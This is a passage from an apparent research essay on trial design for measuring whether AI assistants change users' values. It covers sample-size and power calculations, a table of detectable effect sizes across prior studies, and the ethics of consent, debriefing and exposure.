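The four-arm trial makes two main comparisons: the ordinary assistant with no AI, and the two value-laden assistants with each other. Testing each comparison at the 2.5% significance level keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%, but raises recruitment to about 805 people per arm, or 3,220 in all. Paying each participant $480 would cost about $1.5 million.

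Showing that an effect lasts is harder. If an effect of 0.1 halves within six months, researchers must detect 0.05, which takes four times as many people. If 30% of participants drop out by then, researchers would need to recruit about 3,200 per arm, even if the correlation with the baseline were still 0.8. The trial described here could confirm a lasting effect only if it was still around 0.1 at six months. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 that Kalla found would take about 4,900 finishers per arm.

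The same formula gives the smallest effect that each existing study had an 80% chance of detecting. The figures in the last column are for a hypothetical version of each study that measured values, with a baseline correlation of 0.8.

| Study | People per group compared | Smallest detectable *d*, no baseline | Smallest detectable *d*, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 50 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
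| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | About 62 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | About 77 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 312 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Fang and colleagues, voice against text | About 327 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Kirk and colleagues, warm against cold | About 730 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Kalla, if the groups were equal | About 1,050 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Fréget and colleagues, planned | 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

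By Rahman and colleagues' own calculation, the smallest difference that two groups of 50 can reliably detect is about 0.44. They could detect the immediate shift they found but could easily have missed a lasting one of 0.2. Kirk and colleagues had enough people to detect a fairly small difference in values between users of warm and cold chatbots. Adding a values questionnaire to the next trial of that size would cost little and be a good start, even without a group that doesn't use AI.

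### The ethics of changing values for a study

Researchers who test whether an AI assistant changes people's values risk changing them, and participants can't fully consent to that risk unless they know about it. Asking for their approval afterwards isn't enough, because the change itself may affect their answer. Someone who has become more ambitious may be glad of it, even though she would have refused beforehand.

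*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a discontinued field experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI agents covertly try to persuade users of an online forum. The users had not agreed to take part in a study.

A reasonable compromise is to tell volunteers that the assistants may express different values, that those values might influence them, and that the researchers will explain the exact comparison only at the end. This would alert some people to the purpose and make demand effects more likely, but it would let anyone who objects stay out. The proposed trial of political attitudes goes further, because participants would be told what is being studied.

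Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm during conversations, weekly debriefs and a long explanation at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These safeguards are useful against distress, but a gradual shift in values may not feel like harm, and people may enjoy the conversations that cause it.

Debriefing may not undo a shift in values. Rahman and colleagues explained their purpose and let participants withdraw their data only after the last measurement, so they could not test whether the explanation had any effect. They cite earlier research in which warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. Someone who now cares more about success also has no particular false belief for a debriefing to correct.

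Before running the long trial, researchers could test whether debriefing reverses the shift in people's values. The shift in deontological inclination that Lyu and colleagues produced was still about half a standard deviation after two weeks. Researchers could repeat that experiment and debrief a random half of the participants before the follow-up and the rest after it. With about 63 people in each half of each chatbot's arm, they would have a good chance of detecting a complete reversal in that arm, assuming the half standard deviation is the difference from people without a chatbot. Some people might report their old views just to show that a machine hadn't influenced them, so researchers would also need new dilemmas and a later behavioural test.

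Blocking AI for three months could also harm the jobs of people in the no-AI arm. Almost half of the users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey used generative AI for work. The trial should exclude people who depend on it or exempt their work accounts, even though exemptions would weaken the comparison.

### Running a trial or studying what happens anyway

The best argument for a trial is that people are already exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that 115 million American adults use generative AI, and nobody asked them to consent to a change in values. If ordinary assistants shift people's priorities, a trial of a few thousand volunteers could reveal it while developers can still change their products. Giving volunteers an ordinary assistant for 12 weeks also adds little risk, because many of them would use one anyway.

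That argument doesn't justify the two value-laden assistants, which researchers would design to push people in different directions. A less intrusive trial could compare commercial assistants that already express different values. Differences between the groups would probably be smaller, so the trial would need more people, and they would be harder to attribute to the assistants' values. But nobody would be exposed to an influence created for the study.

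Researchers who rely on natural variation, such as a staggered launch or a long-running panel, don't have to influence anyone, and a panel can follow people for years as they use products they chose. But without random assignment, their estimates could easily be wrong by more than the effect of 0.1 that the trial is designed to detect.

It makes sense to start with the panels and a two-arm trial comparing an ordinary assistant with no AI. Each month without a baseline from the panels makes later comparisons harder. Building assistants to promote particular values would be easier to justify if the trial found an effect worth explaining and researchers already knew whether debriefing can reverse such an effect.
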